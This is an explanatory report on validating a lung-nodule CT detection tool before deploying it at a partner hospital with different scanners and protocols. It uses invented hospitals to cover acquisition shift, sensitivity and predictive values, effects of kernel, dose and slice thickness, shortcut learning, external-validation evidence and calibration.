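# Deploying a clinical AI diagnostic tool at a new site with different imaging protocols: validation, low-confidence signals and accountability

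## The tool, the two hospitals and the measures of accuracy

A clinical AI diagnostic tool is software that analyses medical images, such as X-rays or computed tomography (CT) scans, and flags possible signs of disease. Its makers train it on images from particular hospitals, machines and scan settings. A hospital where the tool works well may want to extend it to a partner facility with different machines and settings. The tool can perform worse there, even when the patients and their diseases are the same, because the images are different. This change in the images is called acquisition shift.

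### From scan to flag

A chest CT examination produces a stack of a few hundred cross-sectional images, and the hospital's image archive sends a copy to the server that runs the tool. The software checks whether it can process the images, and some products reject a scan at this point because of poor image quality or an unsupported file format. The software then converts the images to a standard form and passes them to the model, the part of the software whose parameters the makers fitted to the example images. Running a trained model on new images is called inference.

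Lung nodules are small spots in the lung, generally under 3 cm across, and a few are early cancers. For a tool that looks for them, inference produces a list of candidate spots, each with a position and a score. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the spot more closely resembles the nodules in the training images. The software flags every spot that scores at or above a fixed number, called the operating threshold. *G4 & the balanced metric family*, a paper on the testing of medical devices, gives 0.5 as a common choice, but a maker or a hospital can choose another value. The software sends the flags back to the archive, where the radiologist sees them drawn on the images. Some products also display a confidence score, which is meant to indicate how likely a given output is to be right.

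What a radiologist should do with the output depends on the tool's role. The American College of Radiology, the main US professional body for radiologists, approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) at its annual meeting that year. The guidance covers measurement, triage, detection and diagnosis, among other uses.

Measurement software outputs quantities, such as the volume of a nodule, or traces the outline of an organ. Since June 2026, the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, has had an entry for one class of it, *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*. Triage software moves urgent scans up the reading queue. *Product Classification*, a database of the US Food and Drug Administration, restricts it to prioritising scans and notifying clinicians, without giving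 any further information from the image. Under the eCFR, it may not mark a location on the image or remove a scan from the queue. Diagnosis software characterises a lesion, for instance as suspicious for cancer. The eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* leaves the diagnosis and the care of the patient to the clinician.

Detection software marks areas worth examining. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database describes a lung CT product that helps radiologists review chest scans by highlighting potential nodules. The FDA puts that product in Class 2, the middle of its three risk classes, while software that diagnoses from the same scans falls in Class 3, the highest. A hospital that starts to treat an unmarked scan as normal has therefore changed the tool's role, even if the software is unchanged.

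### Scanners, scan protocols and image files

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the patient from many angles while detectors measure how much radiation gets through. A computer calculates cross-sections of the body from these measurements, a step called reconstruction. Scanners differ in their detectors, the filters that shape the X-ray beam and their reconstruction software, so two scanners can produce somewhat different images of the same chest.

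The scan protocol is the list of settings for an examination. It includes the tube voltage, which controls the energy of the X-rays, and the tube current and exposure time, which control their quantity. Less radiation is safer for the patient but makes the image grainier. The usual dose figure, CTDIvol, describes the average dose for the chosen settings, in milligrays (mGy).

Protocols can differ even among hospitals that plan their scanning together. *Study rationale and design of the PEOPLHE trial* lists the settings for three Italian hospitals in one project. Parma and Pavia use different Siemens models, both at 100 kilovolts, and Parma adds a tin filter to the beam. Catania uses a General Electric machine at 120 kilovolts.

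Reconstruction also involves choosing a kernel, a mathematical filter that sets the balance between sharpness and noise. A sharp kernel brings out edges and fine detail but also grain, while a smooth kernel suppresses all of these. Each manufacturer names its own kernels. For the lung images in the Italian trial, Parma uses "Br48", Pavia "B50f medium sharp" and Catania "Bone plus", and the labels alone are not enough to rank these by sharpness. The kernel is applied to the raw recordings, so a hospital can reconstruct one scan several times without rescanning the patient. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* took the raw data of 100 chest scans, simulated two lower doses by adding noise, and reconstructed the scans at all three doses with a smooth, a medium and a sharp kernel. This produced nine versions of every nodule, with visible differences in texture.

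Slice thickness is the depth of tissue that each cross-section represents. A nodule 6 mm across appears in about six 1 mm slices but only about two 3 mm slices, and the thicker slices blend it with the surrounding lung. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* cites guidelines that recommend slices of 1.5 mm or less for small nodules. Hospitals often keep both thick and thin versions. From the same scan, all three Italian hospitals plan thin, sharper images for the lungs and thicker, smoother ones for the centre of the chest, so someone has to make sure that the archive sends the right version to the tool.

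Much of this information is stored with the images. Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM. *The DICOM Standard*, an introduction to the format, describes a file with two parts, the image data and a header. The header holds the patient's name, the type of scan and the image dimensions, and for CT it has fields for the voltage, exposure, kernel and dose. Reading the headers is the easiest way to learn how another hospital makes its images.

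The headers may have gaps, though. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026), the current text of the standard from the US manufacturers' association that created it, makes the kernel label optional (Type 3) for ordinary CT images. The tube voltage field must be present but may be empty (Type 2). A separate part of the standard, in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026a* (2026), requires a kernel label for original images, along with a group such as lung, bone or soft tissue, but it applies to a different kind of CT file. The scanner determines which kind a hospital has. If the label is missing, staff have to look up the protocol on the scanner.

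### The invented case

This report uses two invented hospitals as its example. Hospital A, the home site, uses a tool that detects and marks lung nodules on chest CT. A radiologist still reads every scan in full. The hospital's scanners all come from one manufacturer and run at a dose of about 2 mGy, with a medium-smooth kernel and 1 mm slices. Its radiologists have used the tool for two years and like it.

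Hospital B, the partner site, has scanners from another maker. Its protocol halves the dose to about 1 mGy and uses a sharp kernel, also with 1 mm slices. These settings are not unusual. *CT acquisition protocols in lung cancer screening*, a survey of institutions around the world, records slices from 0.625 to 1.5 mm and many different kernels. B's managers want the tool running next month. They point out that the software is the same, the two hospitals share an archive, and B is short of radiologists. Nobody has yet checked whether B's scanners are covered by the tool's instructions for use, the document in which its maker sets out the intended use and accepted inputs. Nobody has measured how common nodules are among B's patients either.

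The invented hospitals have four questions to settle:

- What changes in the images at B, and what does the change do to the tool's scores and flags?
- When the tool attaches low confidence to a result, how much does that tell the radiologist, and when should a person take over the case?
- What do the hospitals have to test before the tool goes live at B, and what do they have to watch afterwards?
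- Who decides whether B gets the tool, and who answers for that decision if a patient comes to harm?

### Counting right and wrong answers

All four questions depend on the tool's accuracy, which has several measures. These measures compare the tool's output with the truth, which another method must establish. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reports on diagnostic tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. It uses "gold standard" only for a method free of error.

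Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) note in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test, and that researchers often turn to a panel of experts. Lung nodules are a typical case, since few patients with a small nodule have a biopsy. At the invented hospital A, two radiologists read each test scan without seeing the tool's output, and a third settles their disagreements. The tool's measured accuracy is therefore its agreement with these three people, and a stricter panel would produce different figures from the same scans.

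Suppose A has put 1,000 scans through this procedure. Results are counted per scan, so a scan counts as flagged if the tool marks at least one spot on it.

| Invented hospital A, threshold 0.40 | Nodule present | No nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of scans that show a nodule, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a nodule that the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of scans without a nodule that the tool does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%.

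Both of these measures are calculated separately for scans with a nodule and scans without one. A radiologist at work sees whether the tool flagged a scan and needs to know how likely it is to have a nodule, which the predictive values show. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that have a nodule, 90 of 270, or 33%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged scans that are clear, 720 of 730, or just under 99%. So two flags in three are false alarms at A, even though the tool's sensitivity there is 90%. The radiologists there tolerate this because dismissing a false mark takes seconds.

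Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With A's numbers, this is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or the same 33%. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* works through an example with the same sensitivity and specificity as A's tool. A positive result is right 82% of the time when half of 1,000 people have the condition, but 19% of the time when 5% have it. The negative predictive value rises from 89% in the first case to 99% in the second.

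The table also depends on the operating threshold. If A raised it from 0.40 to 0.60, the tool would flag fewer scans, both with and without nodules. In the invented data, it would catch 76 of the 100 scans with nodules, and false alarms would drop from 180 to 72. Sensitivity would fall to 76% and specificity would rise to 92%. The better setting depends on how the hospital weighs a missed nodule against an unnecessary review, which no statistic can settle. Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to state why they chose a threshold and whether they fixed it in advance, since choosing one after seeing the results tends to make the test look more accurate than it is.

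The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* gives the AUC's range as 0.5, for a test that provides no information, to 1, for a perfect one. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes the AUC more concretely as the probability that a randomly drawn diseased person scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one. A's table allows 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs of scans, and the invented tool's AUC of 0.93 means that the scan with the nodule scores higher in about 83,700 of them. The AUC measures ranking and does not depend on the threshold, so B's managers could not use it to work out how many flags their radiologists would face each day or how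 many nodules would go unmarked.

A's 90% and 80% may not hold at B, because the scanner, the dose and the kernel all differ there and the tool's scores may change as a result. Textbooks seem to disagree on whether sensitivity and specificity are stable. Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that they are not fixed, while Monaghan and colleagues advise readers to treat them as stable features of a test. But Monaghan and colleagues vary only the number of people with the disease, keeping the test, the threshold and the condition the same, and they add that features of the population can affect the result even then. B therefore needs its own table, even though, as the managers point out, the software is the same.

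## How different scanners and scan protocols degrade the tool

B's table may differ from A's because of the scanners, or because B's patients are older, nodules are more common among them, or B's radiologists call more things a nodule. Each cause needs a different remedy, so the hospitals have to know which one they are dealing with.

### Five kinds of shift

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts such differences by their cause, using three quantities. Z is the patient's true anatomy, which nobody can observe directly. X is the image, an imperfect measurement of Z. Y is the label the tool must predict, here "nodule" or "no nodule". A shift is any difference in these quantities, or in the way one depends on another, between the data used to develop the tool and the data it receives in use.

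| Shift | What differs between the hospitals | Notation | Invented example at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The images that the same anatomy produces | P(X given Z) | Half the dose and a sharper kernel |
| Prevalence | The share of patients with the disease | P(Y) | A clinic for heavy smokers sends B its patients |
| Population | The patients' anatomy, through age, sex, habits or genes | P(Z) | Older patients with scarred lungs |
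| Annotation | The label that readers give to the same image | P(Y given X) | B's readers count 3 mm spots and A's do not |
| Manifestation | The way the disease shows in the body | P(Z given Y) | More of B's cancers are faint and hazy |

Under acquisition shift, scanning the same patient at site A and then at site B would produce different images (X), even though the patient's anatomy (Z) would be the same.

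The scheme also distinguishes labels that cause the image's appearance from labels that result from the image. A cancer diagnosis confirmed by biopsy is a cause, because cancer changes how a lung looks. An outline that a radiologist draws on a scan is an effect, because it would change if someone edited the pixels. Castro and colleagues use the terms "prevalence shift" and "manifestation shift" for labels that are causes, and "population shift" and "annotation shift" for labels that are effects. Acquisition shift can occur with either.

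The panel at the invented hospital A judges nodules from the same scans as the tool, so the panel's labels depend partly on image quality. If grain in B's scans hides a small nodule from both the tool and the panel, B's table will record the miss as a correct negative. This alone can make the tool look more accurate at a partner site than it is.

Different types of shift often occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model developed on high-resolution images from a 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. The difference in image quality is acquisition shift. The difference in age mix, which also changes the size and appearance of the prostate, is population shift. A model trained on such data may even learn to predict cancer risk from image quality.

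### When a new scanner looks like new patients

Acquisition shift and prevalence shift are easily confused because both can change how many scans the tool flags. Suppose the tool flags 340 of 1,000 stored scans from the invented hospital B, compared with 270 of 1,000 at A. Two explanations fit these counts exactly. Nodules may be twice as common at B, or they may be just as common as at A and the tool may be mistaking specks of grain for nodules.

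| Invented hospital B, 340 flags in 1,000 scans | If nodules are more common | If grain causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a nodule | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 90 |
| False alarms | 160 | 250 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 72% |
| Positive predictive value | 53% | 26% |

If nodules are more common at site B, the tool works as well there as it did at site A, and B needs more follow-up appointments. If image grain is causing the extra flags, nearly three in four flags at B are false alarms.

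Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that the wrong correction can do harm. A simple recalculation of the tool's probabilities often works when only prevalence has changed, but it can make the probabilities much worse if the images have changed. Methods that correct the images fail when the cause is a change in prevalence.

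Their own method separates the two without knowing which of the new patients are ill:

1. A neural network trained without any diagnoses condenses each image into a list of numbers, called features. Statistical tests compare the features and the tool's scores at the new hospital with those at the old one.
2. If either has changed, an algorithm estimates the new hospital's prevalence from the scores.
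3. The software redraws the old hospital's sample so that it has this estimated prevalence.
4. The test compares the features again. If the difference has gone, prevalence explains it. If the difference remains, the images have changed, and another comparison of the scores shows whether prevalence has changed as well.

The features matter because a change of scanner may not show up in the scores. With 250 mammography examinations from a changed mix of scanners, comparing scores detected the change in only 25% of trials. Comparing features detected it in at least 80%, except when the network had random weights. So B's managers could not take a familiar spread of scores as proof that the images are equivalent.

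However, the method groups acquisition shift and population shift together, because features also change when patients' anatomy does. In the invented case, expert readings of B's scans would show more directly which explanation is right, since specificity is 80% under one and 72% under the other.

### Dose, kernel, slices and processing

Image noise is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the dose. If B used half of A's dose, its images would have about 1.4 times the noise, even with the same scanner and kernel.

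Lowering the scan dose may reduce detection only slightly. Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, added artificial noise to 21 public chest scans and ran a freely available nodule detector on them. The detector found 45.2% of the nodules in the original images, 42.1% at a simulated half dose and 41.3% at a simulated quarter dose. The drop may be small because random noise brightens some pixels and darkens others, so a nodule's average brightness stays the same. But the sample was small, and the detector missed every nodule in two of the scans even before Soliman added noise. Artificial noise also lacks the grain pattern of a real low-dose scan.

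**Kernel.** A sharp kernel adds grain and also changes the pixel values inside a small nodule. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* reports the largest effect in a commercial product, which it tested on 300 screening scans, each reconstructed in several ways. The task was to identify scans with a nodule that should determine the patient's follow-up. Two radiologists found such a nodule in 111 scans. The software identified 86 of these (77.5%) with a medium-soft kernel but only 35 (31.5%) with a sharp one.

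The tool still found most of the nodules, marking 97 of the 111 decisive ones with the medium-soft kernel and 91 with the sharp one, a difference that could be chance. With the sharp kernel, however, it labelled many solid nodules as calcified, and it ignored calcified nodules when deciding whether a scan needed follow-up. This accounted for 58 of the 76 scans it got wrong. A hospital that checked only whether the tool marked the nodules would have noticed little of the problem. The radiologists had judged nodule type on the medium-soft images, which favours that kernel somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 46 percentage points.

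In *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment*, combining a sharp lung kernel with a small field of view led to large overestimates of the volume of some subsolid nodules, which are hazier than solid ones. The edges of subsolid nodules are so weak that noise can be nearly as strong as the edge.

A thick slice blends a small nodule with the surrounding lung, which always lowers the nodule's contrast. Soliman (2026), in *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, ran the same free detector on 154 scans with 408 nodules that all four expert readers had marked. Sensitivity was 84.8% with slices 1 mm apart, 82.4% at 3 mm and 71.6% at 5 mm.

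The effect of slice spacing depends on the size of the nodule. The detector found 92.4% of nodules more than twice as wide as the slice spacing, but 61.4% of those no wider than the spacing. Part of that difference must come from size alone, because small nodules are harder to find at any spacing.

Soliman also reports that, at 5 mm, sensitivity ranged from 61.9% to 79.5% depending on where the nodule happened to lie between two slices. Two patients with the same protocol could therefore have different chances of detection. This result is less secure because the paper describes the confidence intervals for the worst and best positions as separate, but the printed figures overlap (54.4–71.9% and 69.9–87.7%). The paper also claims that the detector's confidence scores do not reflect the effect, but reports no test of this.

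Sensitivity seems to differ little between thin and moderately thin slices. The commercial product's sensitivity was 77.5% at 1 mm and 74.8% at 2 mm, a difference that could be due to chance. Hospital B uses 1 mm slices, so slice thickness would be a problem there only if the archive sent the tool the thick version of a scan.

Scanners also process images with software whose details the manufacturers keep secret. The effects of this software are therefore unknown, as *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out.

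The differences between scanners are sometimes crude. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that one New York hospital used portable X-ray machines from Konica Minolta on its wards and from Fujifilm in its emergency department. The archive held the Fujifilm images with the colours inverted, so that air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

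### One scan, two kernels

Most of these experiments measured whether software finds a nodule. Hospitals also rely on the reported size, because size determines follow-up. The guidelines of the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists, use cut-offs of 6 and 8 mm, so a small measuring error near either one can change a patient's follow-up.

Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, studied this with real pairs of images from the US National Lung Screening Trial. The trial had kept two reconstructions of the same raw data, one with a soft kernel (B30f) and one with a sharp kernel (B80f), so the patient, scanner, dose and time of scan were identical. Soliman ran the free detector on both versions and matched 155 nodules it found in both.

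The reported diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average, enough to move 8 of the 155 nodules (5.2%) across a cut-off. In a larger set of 367 nodules from 110 patients, Soliman counted a nodule as crossing a cut-off only if its diameter changed by more than 0.41 mm, the ordinary variation between repeat scans. Even so, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm changed category (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), as did 5.9% of those between 3 and 6 mm. No nodules above 10 mm changed category. The changes went in both directions, so some patients would get an unnecessary follow-up scan and others would miss one they needed.

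The detector's confidence did not change significantly between the kernels (p = 0.22), so a radiologist watching the confidence score would have had no warning that the size was unreliable.

Soliman also took about 180 scans from another public collection and altered one property at a time by computer. Added noise lowered the detector's confidence, mainly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not change the measured diameters, whereas a simulated change of kernel changed the diameters but not the confidence. If this holds for other tools, hospital B's lower dose would reduce the confidence scores of small nodules towards the operating threshold, and its sharp kernel would separately distort their measured size.

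The study then tested whether the file header recorded such differences, using scans of a phantom, an artificial test object, reconstructed by two methods. Filtered back projection is the traditional calculation, and iterative reconstruction refines the image in repeated steps. The header's kernel field read "STANDARD" for both. A simple classifier using four measurements of the pixels, such as noise and sharpness, distinguished the two reconstructions with an AUC of up to 0.995. On real scans with different kernels, its AUC was about 0.95.

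This shows that a matching kernel label does not guarantee matching images, but the label can still be useful. The two screening-trial kernels have different names, B30f and B80f, and staff at B could see from the protocol that they use a sharp kernel.

The kernel also had much the same effect across manufacturers. Soliman measured how switching from a soft to a sharp kernel changed the detector's internal features for 737 nodules from General Electric, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners. The direction of change was almost identical for all four manufacturers, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The tool's maker could therefore learn something about B's scanners from sharp-kernel images made on other machines, although Soliman calls this result preliminary.

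The study tested only one detector, mostly on solid nodules. Its noise results come from simulations, in which noise lowered the detector's confidence but caused few misses. The simulations also matched reality poorly. The simulated kernel change shifted measured diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real one, but changed fine texture far too little.

The finding that the kernel leaves detection intact has another weakness. The comparison included only the 155 nodules that the detector found with both kernels, so it left out any nodule the detector missed with one of them. The commercial product in the 300-scan study also detected about as many nodules with either kernel, which supports the finding. But its makers had trained its detection software on LUNA16, the public collection that Soliman's detector was also trained on, so the two results are not fully independent.

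### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Software can read images less well when they change, but it can also go wrong because it learned a shortcut in training. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the disease in the training data without being a sign of it. The software does well until it is used at a hospital where that feature no longer predicts the disease.

In a classic 2018 study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems, Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of the images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai in New York. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right were a strong clue, but the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions,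 an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

A disease is much easier to predict from knowing which hospital an image came from if it is much more common at one hospital than at another. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined data, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It scored 0.815 at Indiana University, which had supplied no training images.

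To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in every set. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the shortcut raised the network's score at the two training hospitals to 0.899 but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

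Scanners can provide the same kind of clue within one hospital. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Suppose the makers of the invented tool had collected most of their cancer cases from a specialist centre that used sharp kernels. The tool might then give higher scores to all of B's sharp images, whether or not they show a nodule. Studying how B's settings blur or sharpen a nodule would not reveal this fault, because it would come from the makers' choice of training scans.

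### How far accuracy falls

Zech and colleagues found that networks trained at a single hospital performed moderately worse at others. A network trained on NIH data had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained on Mount Sinai data fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, so those differences could have been due to chance.

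*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers a much broader set of 86 published algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on that data. The loss was at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and at least 0.10 for 24%, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ridley's breakdown of the same algorithms, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, shows that 46.5% changed little and about 5% improved by 0.05 or more.

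Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, compared internal and external test results for 77 studies and found that performance fell by an average of 6% in external tests, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% drop.

Neither average predicts what will happen at a particular hospital. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss. The studies covered different diseases and body parts, the outside test sets were usually smaller, and researchers may have left poor results unpublished, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

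In 2024, Guo and colleagues divided seven public datasets into two groups by scanner manufacturer, trained networks on one group and tested them on both. They repeated each experiment ten times.

| Imaging type | Comparisons | Average change in AUC | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 7 | −0.02 | −0.056 |
| X-ray | 2 | −0.067 | −0.116 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | 4 | −0.097 | −0.286 |

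The researchers suggest that CT is affected least because its settings are more standardised, whereas MRI has many adjustable settings that alter the contrast between tissues. This explanation is plausible, but the ranking is based on little data. The X-ray figure comes from one dataset, and most of the MRI average comes from one prostate experiment, in which the AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505 (no better than guessing). Without that experiment, the other three MRI comparisons average −0.034, which is not far from the CT figure.

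The experiment most relevant to the invented hospitals had networks separate lung nodules that looked highly malignant from those that looked benign. The AUC of networks trained on General Electric scans fell from 0.932 to 0.900 on other makers' scans, and the AUC of those trained on other makers' scans fell from 0.943 to 0.895 on General Electric's. These losses are modest, but the AUC would not reflect a uniform drop in scores, even if it left more nodules below the operating threshold. It also would not reflect the errors in nodule size and type that a sharp kernel can cause.

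Recent reviews sometimes give larger figures. *Impact of CT Intensity and Contrast Variability on Deep-Learning-Based Lung-Nodule Detection* (Khan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar scanners, kernels or doses at 10–20%. This range is a rough indication at best. It appears in the introduction as a summary of earlier work, and the 100 studies reviewed differed too much to produce a combined estimate. Many of them also did not fully report the scan settings.

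The algorithms in the 2022 count date from before May 2021, when most developers trained each network for a single task. Developers now often start with a foundation model, a large network that is trained on a broad collection of images and can be adapted to many tasks. These models might work better on a new scanner.

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, August 2026) suggests that pretrained image networks can still fail badly when images are acquired differently. Sharma and Tapadiva tested 15 of these networks on microscope images of white blood cells. They left the networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, using images from one source. They scored the results with macro-F1. For each cell type, this measure combines the share of those cells found with the share of calls for that type that were correct. It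 then averages the results over five types, and a perfect score is 1.

The classifiers scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on new images from the same source, but their scores fell by 34–72% on three other datasets. DinoBloom-L, the best network on same-source images, ranked tenth of 15 on one of the other datasets, so B's managers could not choose among competing products by their results at A. The classifiers also became overconfident, and the average gap between their confidence and their actual success rate grew from 0.4 to 35 percentage points.

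The fall is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers divided the home images at random instead of by patient, because patient identities were not always available, so cells from one person may have appeared in both training and testing. More importantly, the scanner was only part of the change. The datasets also came from different laboratories with different stains and preparation methods, and one included images taken with a smartphone on a microscope.

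### Isolating the scanner

Every comparison between hospitals also mixes the scanner's effect with other differences. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH's, many of them were too ill to leave the ward, and different software turned the two hospitals' radiology reports into labels. Guo and colleagues sorted their scans by manufacturer, but each manufacturer's machines had scanned different people. If diagnostic software does worse in one group than another, the cause may be the scanner, the patients, the labels or a mixture. Larger samples would measure the combined effect more precisely but would not separate the causes.

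To isolate a scanner's effect, researchers have to image the same patient on different machines. Pathologists can do this easily, because a glass slide of tissue can go through one scanner after another. *SCORPION* (2025), a dataset from the company Lunit, contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, with the images aligned so that the same cells appear in the same place. Any difference in a model's answers for one sample must come from the scanning.

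The best evidence that a new scanner does not always cause trouble comes from *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 339 prostate biopsy slides from 185 patients in the Kurdistan region of Iraq and scanned every slide on a Hamamatsu, a Leica and a small, cheap Grundium machine. Three AI models, trained for the task on slides from Sweden and Norway, then graded the cancers.

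The grades hardly depended on the scanner. Most slides received the same grade on all three machines, and most of the rest differed by one grade. The models' average weighted kappas were 0.905, 0.929 and 0.956, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and larger disagreements count more heavily. A model could be consistent across scanners and still be wrong, but these models also agreed with pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another.

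The study's conditions were favourable. The laboratory cut fresh slides, and staff rescanned any slide on which the automatic focus had failed. Almost half the slides were benign, and telling cancer from healthy tissue is easier than grading it. Even so, the study used slides from real patients, three makes of scanner and models developed without slides from Iraq, and it shows that changing scanners can have little effect on performance.

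*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that foundation models' outputs depended on the scanner when they predicted a genetic mutation in lung cancer from images of the tissue. The prostate result therefore does not show that pathology models in general are safe from scanner effects. The two results may differ because prostate grades depend on the shape of glands, which any decent scanner captures, while signs of a mutation may lie in finer colour and texture, but neither study tested this. A hospital cannot assume that a result for one task, whether reassuring or alarming, holds for another.

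CT is harder to test in this way because each extra scan exposes the patient to more radiation. Researchers can instead reconstruct the raw data from one scan several times, as in the paired kernels of the screening trial and the nine versions of each scan in *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*. This isolates the effect of the kernel and, with simulated noise, the effect of dose. It doesn't capture differences in detectors and X-ray beams, since all versions of a scan come from the same scanner.

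*Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* describes a phantom, an artificial chest containing solid and hazy nodules of 3, 5, 8 and 12 mm, which researchers scanned three times at each of six combinations of voltage and current. Because the researchers placed the nodules themselves, they didn't need an expert panel to establish the correct answers. The drawback is that the nodules are perfect spheres in an otherwise healthy chest, while real ones have irregular edges and lie among scars and blood vessels.

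The invented hospitals could use both methods. If B still has the raw data from recent scans, it can reconstruct them with a medium-smooth kernel close to A's and run the tool on both versions. Any difference in the flags would be due to the kernel alone. Staff could also scan the same phantom at both hospitals with each site's usual protocol, which would compare the complete scanners without involving patients.

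## Why a decision threshold may not carry over to a new site

In an invented example, hospital A flags a scan when the tool gives it a score of 0.40 or more. That threshold suits the scores that A's scans receive. If hospital B's scanners push the scores up or down, the same threshold will flag more or fewer scans, even if the tool separates nodules from healthy lung as well as it does at A.

### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

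A tool that ranks scans correctly, and so has a high AUC, can still fail at a new site. Its calibration can fail, its operating threshold can fail, or both can. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 scans to which it gives a 30% probability of a nodule have one. The threshold fails if it results in more missed nodules or more false alarms than the hospital can accept.

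Suppose B's patients are just like A's, but B's scanners shift every score by 0.20.

| Invented scores at B, threshold 0.40 | Nodules flagged (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Scans flagged (of 1,000) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at A | 90 | 180 | 270 | 0.93 |
| All 0.20 lower | 76 | 72 | 148 | 0.93 |
| All 0.20 higher | 97 | 450 | 547 | 0.93 |

The AUC stays the same because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order. But the tool flags 15% of scans in one case and 55% in another. The lower scores are more dangerous because B's radiologists would see fewer false alarms and might not notice that the tool was missing 24 nodules instead of 10.

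Real scores stay between 0 and 1, and a new scanner rarely shifts them all equally. However, any change that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged, even if it changes how many cases the tool flags.

A model can also rank patients correctly but give them the wrong probabilities. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, imagine a heart attack model whose probabilities are 20 times too low. Its AUC is unaffected, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 2% and go without preventive treatment. Conversely, a tool that gave every scan at A a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, because 10% of A's scans show a nodule, but it would be useless for finding them.

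A poorly calibrated tool can still have a good threshold. If A has counted the nodules detected and the false alarms raised at a threshold of 0.40, it can use that threshold whether or not a score of 0.40 means a 40% chance of a nodule. Poor calibration matters, however, if radiologists read the score as a probability.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the cases into groups with similar stated probabilities. For each group, they take the gap between the average stated probability and the share of cases that have the disease. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

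ECE = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|

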